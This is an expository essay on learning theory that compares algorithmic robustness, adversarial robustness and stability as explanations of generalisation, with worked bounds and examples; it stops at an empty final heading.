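# Robustness and Generalisation in Learning Algorithms: Why Robustness Is Hard to Ensure and Whether the Two Can Be Separated

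## What it means for a learning algorithm to be robust and to generalise

Engineers want machine-learning systems to generalise and to be robust. A system generalises when it does about as well on new data as on the data that trained it. It is robust when small changes to an input leave its performance about the same. A system can have one property without the other. For example, an image classifier may label new photographs accurately and still mislabel a copy of one of them after a change too small for a person to notice. Learning theorists' accounts of how the two properties relate look contradictory. Some hold that robustness is the reason learning generalises, while others find that more robust classifiers are less accurate. Part of the conflict disappears once the terms are defined exactly, because "robust" refers to several different properties and "generalises" does not mean "is accurate".

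### Learning algorithms and their errors

A learning algorithm takes a list of examples, the training set, and returns a function. In the most common case, each example pairs an input with a label, such as an email with "spam" or "not spam", and the function predicts labels for other emails. A loss function scores each prediction. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

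The training error is the average loss over the n training examples. The test error is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. Nobody can compute the test error exactly, since the distribution is unknown, and Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, describe the usual substitute: the average loss on a separate test set that played no part in training. The generalisation gap of a function f is the difference between the two errors,

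$$\text{gap}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\ell(f,z)] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f,z_i),$$

where z is a fresh example, the $z_i$ are the training examples and ℓ is the loss. An algorithm generalises when this gap goes to zero as n grows.

If somebody picked f before collecting any data, the gap between training and test error would be easy to control. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that each 0-1 loss would then be a coin toss with a fixed chance of coming up 1. The training error would be an average of n independent tosses, so it would approach the test error at a rate of 1/√n. With 10,000 examples and a true error rate of one half, the two would typically differ by about half a percentage point. This argument fails when f is learned, because f then depends on the examples used to measure its training error. For example, an algorithm that stores every training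 example in a table and guesses at random on everything else has zero training error. With two equally common classes, its test error is one half, and more data will not help as long as new inputs rarely repeat old ones.

### Why generalising is not the same as being accurate

The opposite extreme is an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the function that labels every email as spam. If half of all emails are spam, its test error is one half, and by the coin-toss argument its training error tends to one half too. The gap vanishes, so the algorithm generalises perfectly. No edit to an email can change the prediction, so in that sense it is also perfectly robust, but it is useless because it can't tell spam from other email.

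Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, distinguish consistency from generalisation. A learning rule is consistent if its test error approaches the lowest that any function in its class can reach, and it generalises if the gap between its training and test errors shrinks to zero. A rule that always returns the same function generalises but may not be consistent. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the similar example of an untrained neural network, whose gap is small although its test error may be very large. Since test error is training error plus the gap, a small gap is useful only if the training error is also small.

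A rule can also be accurate without generalising, though the known example is artificial. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a problem in which the examples are numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner must return a finite set of numbers. The loss is 1 if an example is in the set and 0 otherwise. Their rule returns the training sample itself, or the empty set if some number occurs twice. On a continuous distribution, every training number is in the set, so the training error is 1. A fresh number almost surely misses the set, so the test error is 0, the best possible. Test error minus training error therefore stays at −1 however large the sample. They also show that this cannot happen in ordinary supervised classification when the problem is learnable, meaning that some rule is consistent at a uniform rate across all distributions, so the constant predictor is the more relevant example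 for classification.

### Robustness as a property of the algorithm

The definition that started the theoretical debate comes from Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*. They took the idea from robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics that looks for the decision with the best worst case when some parameter is uncertain. Informally, an algorithm is robust if a test example close to a training example gets a similar loss. To make "close" precise, let Z be the space of all possible examples, each an input with its label. An algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if there is a way to cut Z into K disjoint cells such that, for every training set s, every example $s_i$ in it and every z in Z,

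$$s_i \text{ and } z \text{ in the same cell} \;\Longrightarrow\; |\ell(A_s, s_i) - \ell(A_s, z)| \le \varepsilon(s),$$

where $A_s$ is the function that the algorithm returns after training on s. The tolerance ε may depend on the training set. The number K and the cells may not.

Xu and Mannor's first illustration is a classifier with a margin. Its decision boundary is the surface where the predicted label changes, and every training input lies at least a distance γ from that surface. The input space can be divided into pieces so small that any two points in the same piece are less than γ apart, and each piece can then be split by label into two cells. A fresh example that shares a cell with a training example has the same true label, and it lies too near the training input for the prediction to differ. The two predictions are therefore both right or both wrong, so their losses are equal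 and ε is 0. K is twice the number of pieces. For inputs between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, ten pieces are enough and K is 20. The constant predictor needs only two cells, one per label, so it is (2, 0)-robust.

The cells must be fixed before the data arrive. If an analyst could draw them afterwards, each training example could have its own cell, with one more cell for the rest of the space. No cell would then contain both a training example and any other point, so every algorithm would count as (n + 1, 0)-robust, even a lookup table that gives arbitrary answers on all new inputs. With cells fixed in advance, the lookup table fails because a cell that contains a training example also contains nearby inputs on which the table is wrong. In practice a margin is known only after training, so Xu and Mannor also prove a version of their main result that holds for all values of K at once, with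 a slightly weaker guarantee.

The number of fixed cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At ten steps along each input, a problem with d inputs needs 10^d cells, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, needs 10^784. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, list applications of the definition from support vector machines to facial recognition, but they count the size of K, the number of cells, among its chief disadvantages for this reason. The usual constructions also need a bounded space. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) describes a case where that assumption is unsound because the inputs are samples from a statistical distribution and may have no upper limit.

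The definition is also very strict with the 0-1 loss. Two losses are either equal or differ by 1, so ε can only be 0 or 1. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, point out that a single wrong prediction can therefore raise ε to 1, the same value as for the worst possible model. Xu and Mannor relax the definition with pseudo-robustness, which requires the condition to hold for only some of the training examples and adds a penalty to the generalisation bound for the rest.

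### Adversarial robustness and robust error

Engineers who call a classifier robust usually mean something different. They choose a perturbation radius r, the largest change to an input that the classifier must withstand, and they ask for the correct label at the input and at every point within r of it. This is adversarial robustness, so named because an attacker is free to search that neighbourhood for the worst point. The robust error is the share of test inputs for which some point within the radius is misclassified:

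$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \Pr\big[\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le r \text{ has } f(x')\ne y\big].$$

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split this quantity in two. An input can count towards the robust error because the classifier gets the input itself wrong, which is ordinary error. Otherwise the classifier gets the input right but changes its answer somewhere within the radius, which means that the decision boundary passes within r of the input. They call the share of such inputs the boundary error. No input falls under both headings, so the shares add up:

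$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{ordinary}} + R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

If a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 test images, and 300 of the other 950 lie within r of its decision boundary, its ordinary error is 5%, its boundary error 30% and its robust error 35%. Robust error is never smaller than ordinary error, and the two are equal when r is zero.

In a toy problem by Zhang and colleagues, the constant predictor has a lower robust error than a perfectly accurate classifier. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. Each stripe is as wide as the perturbation radius r. The classifier that follows the stripes exactly has an ordinary error of 0, but every point lies within r of the edge of a stripe, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. The classifier that always answers "positive" has an ordinary error of 1/2, and its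 boundary error is 0 because it has no decision boundary. Its robust error is therefore 1/2, the lowest that any classifier can reach on this problem. If the stripes were ten times as wide as r, only about a fifth of the points would lie within r of an edge, and the accurate classifier would have both the lower ordinary error and the lower robust error.

Adversarial robustness and (K, ε)-robustness are different properties. The constant predictor is (2, 0)-robust but has a robust error of one half, because (2, 0)-robustness requires only equal losses within each region, even if the predictions are wrong. Majority voting, another of Xu and Mannor's examples, shows the difference more clearly. It divides the input space into K regions in advance and gives each region the most common label among its training examples. The prediction is constant within each region, so the algorithm is (2K, 0)-robust,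 but an arbitrarily small step can change the predicted label of an input right beside the border between two regions. A proof about one kind of robustness therefore establishes nothing about the other without a further proof connecting them.

*Does Order Matter* (2026) defines the robust generalisation gap as the robust error on the distribution minus the robust error on the training set. A classifier may withstand every perturbation of its training inputs and still fail on perturbed test inputs, which makes this gap large.

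### Stability and resistance to corrupted data

Stability concerns changes to the training set. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, measure it by removing or replacing one training example, retraining, and comparing the losses of the two resulting functions. Under uniform stability, the strongest of their versions, removing any one example changes the loss at any point by at most β, and they call an algorithm stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/n. To test a spam filter for stability, an engineer deletes one email from the training set, retrains, and checks whether the new filter behaves like the old one. To test it for robustness, the engineer keeps the same filter and changes a word in an incoming email. The lookup table shows that the two tests measure different things, because deleting one entry changes its answer only for that email, while changing a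 word in an incoming copy of any stored email makes it guess.

In statistics, "robust" has an older and different meaning, which is that a few wildly wrong training examples cannot spoil the result. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, is not robust in this sense, because one point placed far enough from the rest can swing those directions towards itself. Xu and Mannor nonetheless prove that the method is robust in their sense when all data lie within a distance B of the origin. They see no contradiction, because this assumption excludes distant outliers. Their tolerance ε grows in proportion to B, so allowing more distant outliers weakens the guarantee.

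### Smoothness and capacity

Arguments about robustness rely heavily on the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest rate at which its output changes per unit of change in its input. The function 3x has a Lipschitz constant of 3, a constant function has 0, and a function with a sudden jump has none. A small constant means a smooth function. If a classifier predicts by the sign of a score, the score's Lipschitz constant guarantees that small enough changes to the input can't flip the prediction. For example, if the score at some input is 2 and the constant is 4, no change to the input smaller than 0.5 can flip the prediction.

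Smoothness also gives (K, ε)-robustness. If the loss has Lipschitz constant c and no cell is wider than γ, two examples in the same cell differ in loss by at most cγ, which serves as ε. Narrower cells lower ε but raise K. For neural networks, c can be large. Xu and Mannor consider a network of d layers in which the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most α and the activation function has Lipschitz constant β. The output then changes by at most (αβ)^d times the change in the input. With α = 2, β = 1 and ten layers, this factor is 1,024, whatever the number of units in each layer.

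Capacity is the richness of the set of functions that a learning algorithm can return. The crudest measure is the number of adjustable parameters. Jakubovitz and colleagues describe two finer measures. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can separate three points (not all on one line) under any assignment of two labels, but for any four points there is an assignment they cannot separate. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions can fit labels chosen by coin tosses. For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most a, on n inputs of length at most b, it is at most ab/√n, so small weights can limit capacity even when there are many parameters. Large networks usually have far more parameters than training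 examples. Classical theory suggests that they should fit noise and predict badly, but in practice they often predict well.

### Four views of the relation

Xu and Mannor hold that learning algorithms generalise because they are robust, and they prove that a looser condition, weak robustness, is necessary and sufficient for generalisation. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, accept that robustness is sufficient for a small generalisation gap but deny that a given model on a given dataset needs it. Zhang and colleagues' stripes example illustrates the view that robustness lowers accuracy. The remaining view is that the two are compatible and that any loss of accuracy comes from particular methods or data. For instance, *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) proposes a change to adversarial training (training on the worst perturbed version of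 each example) that is meant to ease the trade-off.

These views answer two separate questions. Xu and Mannor disagree with Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio over whether an algorithm must be robust to generalise. Their disagreement concerns the generalisation gap, and "robust" refers to the loss near training examples. The other question is whether robustness reduces accuracy, which is measured by test error, and there "robust" means adversarially robust. Someone could consistently hold that every algorithm that generalises is weakly robust and also that adversarial robustness makes a classifier less accurate.

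## The view that robustness is what makes learning generalise

Before Xu and Mannor, learning theorists explained generalisation mainly by limited capacity or by stability. Xu and Mannor offer robustness as another explanation. If a model treats a new example much as it treats a nearby training example, and the training sample has about the right share of examples in each part of the space, then the average loss on new data must be close to the average loss on the training data. They turn this into a widely used bound on the generalisation gap. They also prove that a looser kind of robustness is necessary for generalisation, and conclude that robustness is a "fundamental property" of algorithms that learn, though this conclusion has much weaker support than the bound.

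### The bound and its proof

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and M, the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the algorithm is (K, ε)-robust. Xu and Mannor prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\text{test error} - \text{training error}| \;\le\; \varepsilon(s) + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here δ is the chance, often set at 0.05, of drawing a training sample so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. The tolerance ε(s) allows for differences in loss within a cell. The square root, which can be called the sampling term, allows for a sample with too many examples in some cells and too few in others.

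The proof first bounds the total discrepancy $\sum_i |n_i/n - p_i|$, where $p_i$ is the true probability of cell i and $n_i$ is the number of the n training examples that fall in it. This discrepancy equals twice the largest amount by which any union of cells is over-represented in the sample. For a single union, this excess is the error of an average of n coin tosses, and the chance that it reaches λ/2 is at most exp(−nλ²/2). K cells have 2^K unions, so the chance that the total discrepancy reaches λ is at most 2^K exp(−nλ²/2). Setting this last expression equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the bound.

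Let $a_i$ be the learned function's average loss on fresh examples from cell i, so that the test error is $\sum_i p_i a_i$. Replacing each $p_i$ by the observed share $n_i/n$ changes this sum by at most M times the total discrepancy, because no $a_i$ exceeds M. For example, if two cells have probability 0.5 each and average losses of 0.1 and 0.3, the test error is 0.2. If 52% of the sample falls in the first cell, the reweighted sum is 0.196.

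The reweighted sum is the training error with each example's loss replaced by the average loss of its cell. By robustness, each training example's loss is within ε of every loss in its cell, and so within ε of their average. The reweighted sum therefore differs from the training error by at most ε, and adding the two differences gives the bound.

The simple coin-toss argument fails because the learned function depends on the same examples that measure its error. This argument avoids that problem by applying the coin tosses only to how many examples land in each cell. The analyst fixes the cells before seeing the data, so the counts do not depend on the learned function, and it doesn't matter how the algorithm chose that function or how many others it could have chosen. *COMPLEX* (2026), on a classifier for data summarised by their geometric shape, likewise fixes the scale of the cells before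 drawing the sample, and ε is then 0 whenever the training classes lie far enough apart.

Because only the counts are random, Xu and Mannor can adapt the proof to other settings with little work. In a Markov chain, each example depends on the one before, like the successive positions of a robot. If the influence of the starting point fades quickly, the share of examples in each cell still converges to its long-run probability, and a similar bound holds. The proof can also handle a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. For losses of at most 1, the bound then grows by the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each cell. Moving 3% of the probability from one cell to another adds 0.06, while a shift within a cell adds nothing. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris, 2025) extends the approach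 to neural networks that make predictions about the nodes and links of a graph, where examples depend on one another. This extension needs a slightly stronger condition, that the same ε holds for every training set.

A pseudo-robust version of the bound also allows the robustness condition to fail for some training examples. If it fails for 2% of them, this version adds a term of 0.02M. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* uses it to handle unbounded inputs, dividing only a bounded region into cells and adding a term for the few examples that fall outside it.

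The same proof shows that, for all functions at once, the test error is at most the sampling term plus the average, over the training examples, of the worst loss anywhere in each example's cell. Xu and Mannor propose training by minimising that average. Adversarial training minimises the same kind of average, but takes the worst loss in a ball around each example instead of in its cell. They also cite their earlier finding that two standard methods, the support vector machine and lasso, are each mathematically equivalent to minimising the training loss under the worst perturbation of the data from a certain set. This is probably the best argument for their causal claim, because it shows that the penalty terms in these methods, which statisticians usually think of as limits on capacity, also protect against perturbed data.

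### Which algorithms are robust

Majority voting over K regions fits the theory best. It is (2K, 0)-robust, so only the sampling term, of order √(K/n), remains. Xu and Mannor point out that no analysis could improve on that order, because it matches the known worst-case limit for rules of this kind. With 10,000 examples and 100 regions, each region has about 100 votes. If the true split in a region is 52 to 48, the wrong label will often win by chance.

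A support vector machine separates two classes with a linear boundary, sometimes after mapping the inputs into another space. Training minimises its average loss plus a penalty of c times the squared length of its weight vector. Xu and Mannor bound its sensitivity by comparing it with a machine whose weights are all zero, which has an average loss of 1 and no penalty. The trained machine's average loss and penalty therefore sum to at most 1, so its penalty is at most 1 and its weight vector has length at most 1/√c. Without a mapping, moving an input by γ then changes the loss by at most γ/√c, which serves as ε and equals 5γ when c = 0.04.

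Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, again multiplied by a constant c. It is popular because this penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of relevant inputs. Comparing the solution with zero weights, as before, shows that the absolute weights sum to at most Y/c, where Y is the average squared output in the training set. For cells of width γ, ε is then (Y/c + 1)γ, which is 11γ when Y = 1 and c = 0.1. Since Y comes from the data, this example shows why the definition lets ε depend on the training set.

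For neural networks the guaranteed ε is much larger, because it can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In the ten-layer example of the previous section, the factor was 1,024. Reducing ε to 0.1 would then require cells about 0.0001 wide, so a network with just two inputs between 0 and 1 would need about a hundred million of them. The factor is only an upper limit on how sharply the loss can change. A trained network may be far smoother, but this improves the bound only if someone has proved it.

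Networks with no limit on the number of units per layer have infinite VC dimension, so a bound based on VC dimension does not limit their generalisation error. The robustness bound still applies, because ε does not depend on the number of units. Xu and Mannor note that this agrees with an earlier result by Bartlett, who used a different method to show that the size of a network's weights matters more than the number of its units.

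### Lasso is robust but not stable

Stability is the leading alternative to robustness as an explanation of why algorithms generalise, but it cannot explain why lasso does, because lasso is not stable. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) proves that no sparse algorithm, meaning one that sets many weights to zero, can be stable. Regression with a penalty on the squared weights is stable, so by the same theorem it cannot be sparse.

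*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves that lasso's stability bound does not shrink as the training set grows, using an example in which the algorithm gets two copies of every input. For instance, a model might predict house prices from two figures for floor area, one from the seller's listing and one from the land registry, which agree for every ordinary house in the training set. Lasso's penalty is the same whether it puts all the weight on the listing or on the registry, so the two solutions tie. Adding one absurd record, with a listed area of 0, a registered area of 100 and a price of 0, breaks the tie, because putting all the weight on the listing predicts this record perfectly. If the record is removed, lasso may put the weight w on the registry instead, and its error on that record rises from 0 to 100w. This can happen however many ordinary houses the training set contains. A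 penalty on squared weights avoids the problem because it is lowest when the two copies share the weight equally, which leaves no tie.

Both of lasso's solutions have the same sum of absolute weights, so they have the same ε. The absurd record loosens the robustness bound only slightly because it has a cell of its own, and an improbable cell contributes little to the test error. Uniform stability, by contrast, takes the worst case over all possible records, however improbable.

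Bellet (2012), in *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees*, made practical use of this difference. Metric learning fits a measure of distance to pairs of examples so that similar examples are close together. Earlier frameworks could not give guarantees for metric-learning methods with sparse penalties, but Bellet obtained them by adapting robustness to pairs.

The lasso example rules out uniform stability as the general reason that learning generalises, but it doesn't show that robustness is the reason. The theorem about lasso doesn't cover weaker notions of stability that average over examples instead of taking the worst one. Lasso's small capacity could also explain why it generalises, since it learns a linear function. Kawaguchi and colleagues add that some algorithms are stable without being robust, and they treat the two properties as tools for different problems.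 In one of their examples, regularised least squares with outputs of up to B, the stability bound grows with B² even if outputs that large almost never occur, while a robustness bound can exclude most of the space where no data fall.

### The trade-off between fine and coarse cells

Applying the bound requires choosing a cell width, and changing the width lowers one term while raising the other. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, each with two inputs between 0 and 1 and one of two possible labels, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by no more than the larger of the changes in the two inputs. With δ = 0.05, the bound is as follows.

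| Steps along each input | Cells K | ε | Sampling term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 128 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 800 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Eight steps is the best choice here, and the guarantee is that training and test error differ by at most 0.26. In general, for a loss with Lipschitz constant c in d dimensions, cells of width γ number about γ^(−d). Leaving out the small term in δ, the bound is

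$$c\,\gamma + M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2}{n\,\gamma^{d}}}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives a best width of order n^(−1/(d+2)), and the bound then shrinks at the same rate. Halving the bound takes 2^(d+2) times as much data, which is 16 times as much in two dimensions and 4,096 times in ten.

If each of the d inputs is divided into ten intervals and there are two labels, K is 2·10^d. For 10,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.17 with two inputs, 0.53 with three and 1.67 with four. The gap cannot exceed 1 when losses lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is vacuous with four inputs. Reducing the sampling term to 0.1 in that case would take about 2.8 million examples.

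Xu and Mannor acknowledge that, for support vector machines and lasso, their bound depends exponentially on the dimension, while bounds based on VC dimension depend on it only linearly. They attribute this to their analysis, which uses the smoothness of these methods but ignores their linearity. For classifiers with a margin, their bound improves on an older one by Bartlett. It requires on the order of K/t² examples to reduce the sampling error to t, while Bartlett's requires more by a factor of about ln²(1/t). The advantage is modest, because other researchers had already removed a similar factor for boosting and neural networks by other means.

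These numbers weaken the causal claim as well as the bound. Linear methods with hundreds of inputs often generalise from a few thousand examples. Robustness with fixed cells cannot explain this, since the bound would allow a gap of any size. Lasso is robust, but something else, most likely its linearity and the limit on its weights, must explain why it needs so little data.

### Counting only the occupied cells

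Xu and Mannor suspected that cells adapted to the data would help, but they could not extend their proof to such cells. The obstacle was the √K in the sampling term. As Kawaguchi and colleagues recount, Agrawal and Jia claimed an improvement in 2017 and acknowledged in 2020 that Qian and colleagues had refuted it. Qian and colleagues also proved that some distributions really do produce a total discrepancy of order √K. Kawaguchi and colleagues found a way round this by letting the bound depend on the sample. They keep the fixed cells but count the number T of cells that contain at least one training example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error exceeds the training error by at most

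$$\varepsilon(s) + \zeta\left[(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right],$$

where ζ is the largest loss of the function that the algorithm actually returned. The older bound uses M instead, which has to cover every function that the algorithm could have returned.

The empty cells make the proof difficult. There may be a huge number of them, and bounding the probability of each one separately would bring √K back. Kawaguchi and colleagues bound their total probability instead. Every training example is in an occupied cell, so the shares of the occupied cells add up to 1. If the true probabilities of these cells are not much below their shares, they must add up to nearly 1 as well, which leaves little probability for all the empty cells combined. So it is enough to control the T occupied cells. Nobody knows in advance which cells these will be, so the estimate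 has to hold for all K cells at once, which introduces the logarithm of K.

If the 10,000 examples in the four-input problem fall into just 20 of the 20,000 cells, the sampling term with ζ = 1 drops from 1.67 to about 0.45. Real data may well be this concentrated. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that if the cell probabilities, ranked from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially, then T grows only with a power of ln n and does not depend on K. For instance, if the k-th largest probability is at most exp(−k/2), then 10,000 examples occupy at most about 25 cells with probability 0.95.

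The new bound can be worse than the old one. With two inputs and all 200 cells occupied, its sampling term is 1.38, compared with 0.17 for the old bound. An analyst can compute both and use the smaller, but must split δ between them. The new bound's value also cannot be known before the training data arrive, a drawback that Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge.

They measured T and K on seven image collections, including MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They cut up the space of images in three ways:

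- a grid with ten steps for every pixel
- clusters around unlabelled images, in which each labelled image joins its nearest unlabelled one
- a coarse grid on three random weighted averages of the pixels

T was far below K on every collection with all three methods, and they conclude that their bound is "significantly tighter" in every case. But T cannot exceed n, so it must be far below K whenever there are many more cells than examples. Whether the bound is useful depends on how large T ln K is relative to n.

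On the pixel grid, MNIST has K = 10^784 cells, and the old sampling term has 390 digits. The logarithm of K is only about 1,805, so the new term is at most about 3,700, even if every image has its own cell. This is far smaller, but the bound is still vacuous. For the new term to fall below 1, all 60,000 images would have to fit into three cells, and two images share a cell only if they agree to within about a tenth at every pixel. The bound from the clusters is probably little better. If 55,000 MNIST images serve as centres for 5,000 labelled ones, the labelled images would have to fall into at most 36 clusters for the term to fall below 1.

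With the random averages, Kawaguchi and colleagues report fewer than 30 occupied cells out of K = 100, for about 60,000 images. Here the sampling term is small, but the old bound gives the better value. With δ = 0.05 and both loss limits set to 1, 30 occupied cells give a new term of about 0.16, while the old one is about 0.05. The new term would be smaller only if the images occupied one or two cells. (Their appendix describes ten steps along each of three averages, which would make 1,000 cells. The terms would then be 0.19 and 0.15, so the old bound still wins.)

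Such coarse cells can also make ε large, and the experiments did not measure ε. An average over all the pixels mostly reflects how bright an image is, so one cell may contain every possible image of a "7" with roughly the same brightness. Robustness requires similar losses across the whole cell, including on images that nobody would ever draw. Under the 0-1 loss, a single misclassified image in the same cell as a correctly classified training example raises ε to 1. The measurements show that real images occupy a tiny part of the available space, which matters for any theory of generalisation, but they do not yet give a useful guarantee for an image classifier.

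### Weak robustness and the equivalence theorem

The bounds so far show only that robust algorithms generalise. To claim that robustness is what makes learning work, Xu and Mannor also need the converse, that algorithms that generalise are robust. This is false for (K, ε)-robustness, because some algorithms generalise without it, so they loosen the definition.

Fix an endless sequence of training examples and train the algorithm on the first n of them, s(n). Write L(f, t) for the average loss of a function f on a sample t. The algorithm is weakly robust on this sequence if, for each n, there is a collection $D_n$ of possible samples of size n such that a fresh sample belongs to $D_n$ with probability tending to 1, and

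$$\max_{t\in D_n}\big|L(A_{s(n)},t)-L(A_{s(n)},s(n))\big|\;\to\;0.$$

An algorithm is weakly robust on a training sequence if nearly every fresh sample gives about the same average loss as the training sample did. Xu and Mannor prove that an algorithm generalises on a training sequence if and only if it is weakly robust on that sequence.

This is the definition in their 2012 journal article. In Xu and Mannor's first version, from 2010, the loss on fresh samples only had to be no higher than the training loss in the limit, and they defined generalisation in the same one-sided way. The artificial rule of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which has a training error of 1 and a test error of 0, therefore generalises under the 2010 definition but not the 2012 one.

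For the first half of the proof, suppose that the algorithm is weakly robust. Its test error equals the expected average loss on a fresh sample of size n. Samples inside $D_n$ have an average loss close to the training error. Samples outside $D_n$ can have an average loss as high as M, but their probability tends to zero, so they hardly affect the expectation. The test error therefore approaches the training error.

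Now suppose that the algorithm generalises. Let $D_n$ contain all samples on which the learned function's average loss is within a small distance of its test error, and let that distance shrink slowly as n grows. A fresh sample is independent of the learned function, so its average loss is an ordinary average of independent terms, and it lands in $D_n$ with probability tending to 1. Since the test error is close to the training error by assumption, every sample in $D_n$ has an average loss close to the training error. That is weak robustness. (Xu and Mannor argue by contradiction, but they rely on the same fact about averages.)

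The theorem is poor evidence for the causal claim because weak robustness nearly restates generalisation, so it is unsurprising that the two are equivalent. For losses between 0 and 1, the average loss on a fresh sample of 10,000 examples is within 0.02 of the test error with probability above 99.9%, whatever the function is and however it was learned. Saying that the loss on nearly every large fresh sample is close to the training error is therefore almost the same as saying that the test error is close to the training error.

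The definition of weak robustness also makes no reference to distance, although the idea of closeness gave robustness its appeal. Xu and Mannor suggest thinking of a sample in $D_n$ as a perturbed copy of the training set, but a fresh sample need not contain a single point near a training example. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same jagged function is weakly robust, even though neighbouring inputs may get unrelated predictions. The theorem therefore does not show that a learner must treat similar examples alike.

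Xu and Mannor argue that their theorem answers a question nobody had answered, because earlier characterisations were narrower. Some applied only to algorithms that minimise the training error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues characterised learnable problems by a form of stability, but learnability requires a rate of convergence that holds for all distributions at once. In ordinary supervised learning, that amounts to requiring a finite VC dimension. Weak robustness applies to any algorithm with a bounded loss, and the rate may differ from one distribution to another. The claim about scope is fair, but it would matter more if weak robustness were easier to check than generalisation itself. Checking it means finding out how the learned function performs on fresh samples, which is also how an engineer would estimate the test error.

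A better reply is that weak robustness gives the stronger conditions a common framework. If, for every ε above zero, an algorithm is (K, ε)-robust for some fixed K, then it is weakly robust, by the same counting of examples in cells that proves the main bound. The theorem does not settle how much geometry can be added back to weak robustness before it stops being necessary for generalisation, and neither does its extension to other kinds of learning. Bellet proves the same equivalence for metric learning, as one would expect of a result that rests mainly on the behaviour of averages.

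Xu and Mannor suggest cells that change with the training set as a possible middle ground. Nearest-neighbour methods, which give a new input the label of the closest training examples, divide the space in this way and have no natural fixed cells. The current proof does not cover these methods because it assumes that the cells are independent of the training set. Xu and Mannor also leave open whether robustness is necessary for consistency, which means reaching the lowest possible test error as the data grow. They show only that an algorithm is consistent if it is weakly robust and its training error approaches the minimum as the data grow.

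## The view that robustness is enough for generalisation but not required

Xu and Mannor's bound shows that robust algorithms generalise, but it implies nothing about algorithms that are not robust. One can therefore accept the bound and still deny that generalisation requires robustness. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio took this position in 2017, and simple examples support them. It is less clear how much a merely sufficient condition explains, since the bound is vacuous for most models that people use. Later researchers have tried to make the bound informative by averaging the sensitivity of the loss instead of taking its worst value.

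### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Experiments had shown that deep networks that predicted well on ordinary photographs could also memorise random labels. This seemed paradoxical because functions that can fit random labels have too much capacity for the classical bounds to guarantee a small generalisation gap. In response, Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio argue that there is no contradiction, because an upper bound on the gap has the form "if p, then q". Here q is "the gap is small" and p is "the capacity is small", "the algorithm is stable" or "the algorithm is robust". The gap can be small even if all of these conditions fail.

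Lower bounds in learning theory also show that some of these conditions are necessary, but only for certain distributions. Their proofs construct a worst case for the learner, which photographs such as those in CIFAR-10 need not resemble. A condition that is necessary across all possible problems may therefore be unnecessary for a particular one.

To prove the point for any given problem, Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio take a dataset S and a function f with a small gap on it. They define a learner that returns f if its training set is exactly S and an arbitrarily jagged function otherwise. This learner is neither robust nor stable, yet its gap on S is small. The construction is valid but not very persuasive, because f may be smooth, in which case the learner returns jagged functions only for datasets that nobody collected.

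It does illustrate their more general observation that the gap depends only on the trained function, the data distribution and the training set, not on how the algorithm would have behaved on other training sets. They therefore propose the open problem of explaining the gap from those three things alone.

Their theorem on linear models gives a more natural example. Such a model can have training and test errors arbitrarily close to zero and still have arbitrarily large weights, provided that the inputs do not vary in some direction. In the house-price data, for instance, the floor area could appear twice, once from the listing and once from the land registry. If the true price is £3,000 per square metre, a model that predicts prices in thousands of pounds can put a weight of 1,003 on the listing figure and −1,000 on the registry figure, and it will predict every price correctly as long as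 the two figures agree. An error of one square metre in the registry figure moves the prediction by a million pounds. The model therefore generalises perfectly to ordinary records, in which the figures always agree, without being robust.

Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio also object to fixing the cells in advance. They note that work applying the margin argument to deep networks gives useful bounds but does not avoid the exponential growth in the number of cells.

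Even if generalisation does not always require robustness, robustness may still be the reason that a particular deep network generalises. Testing this requires measurements on real networks.

### A learner that generalises without being robust

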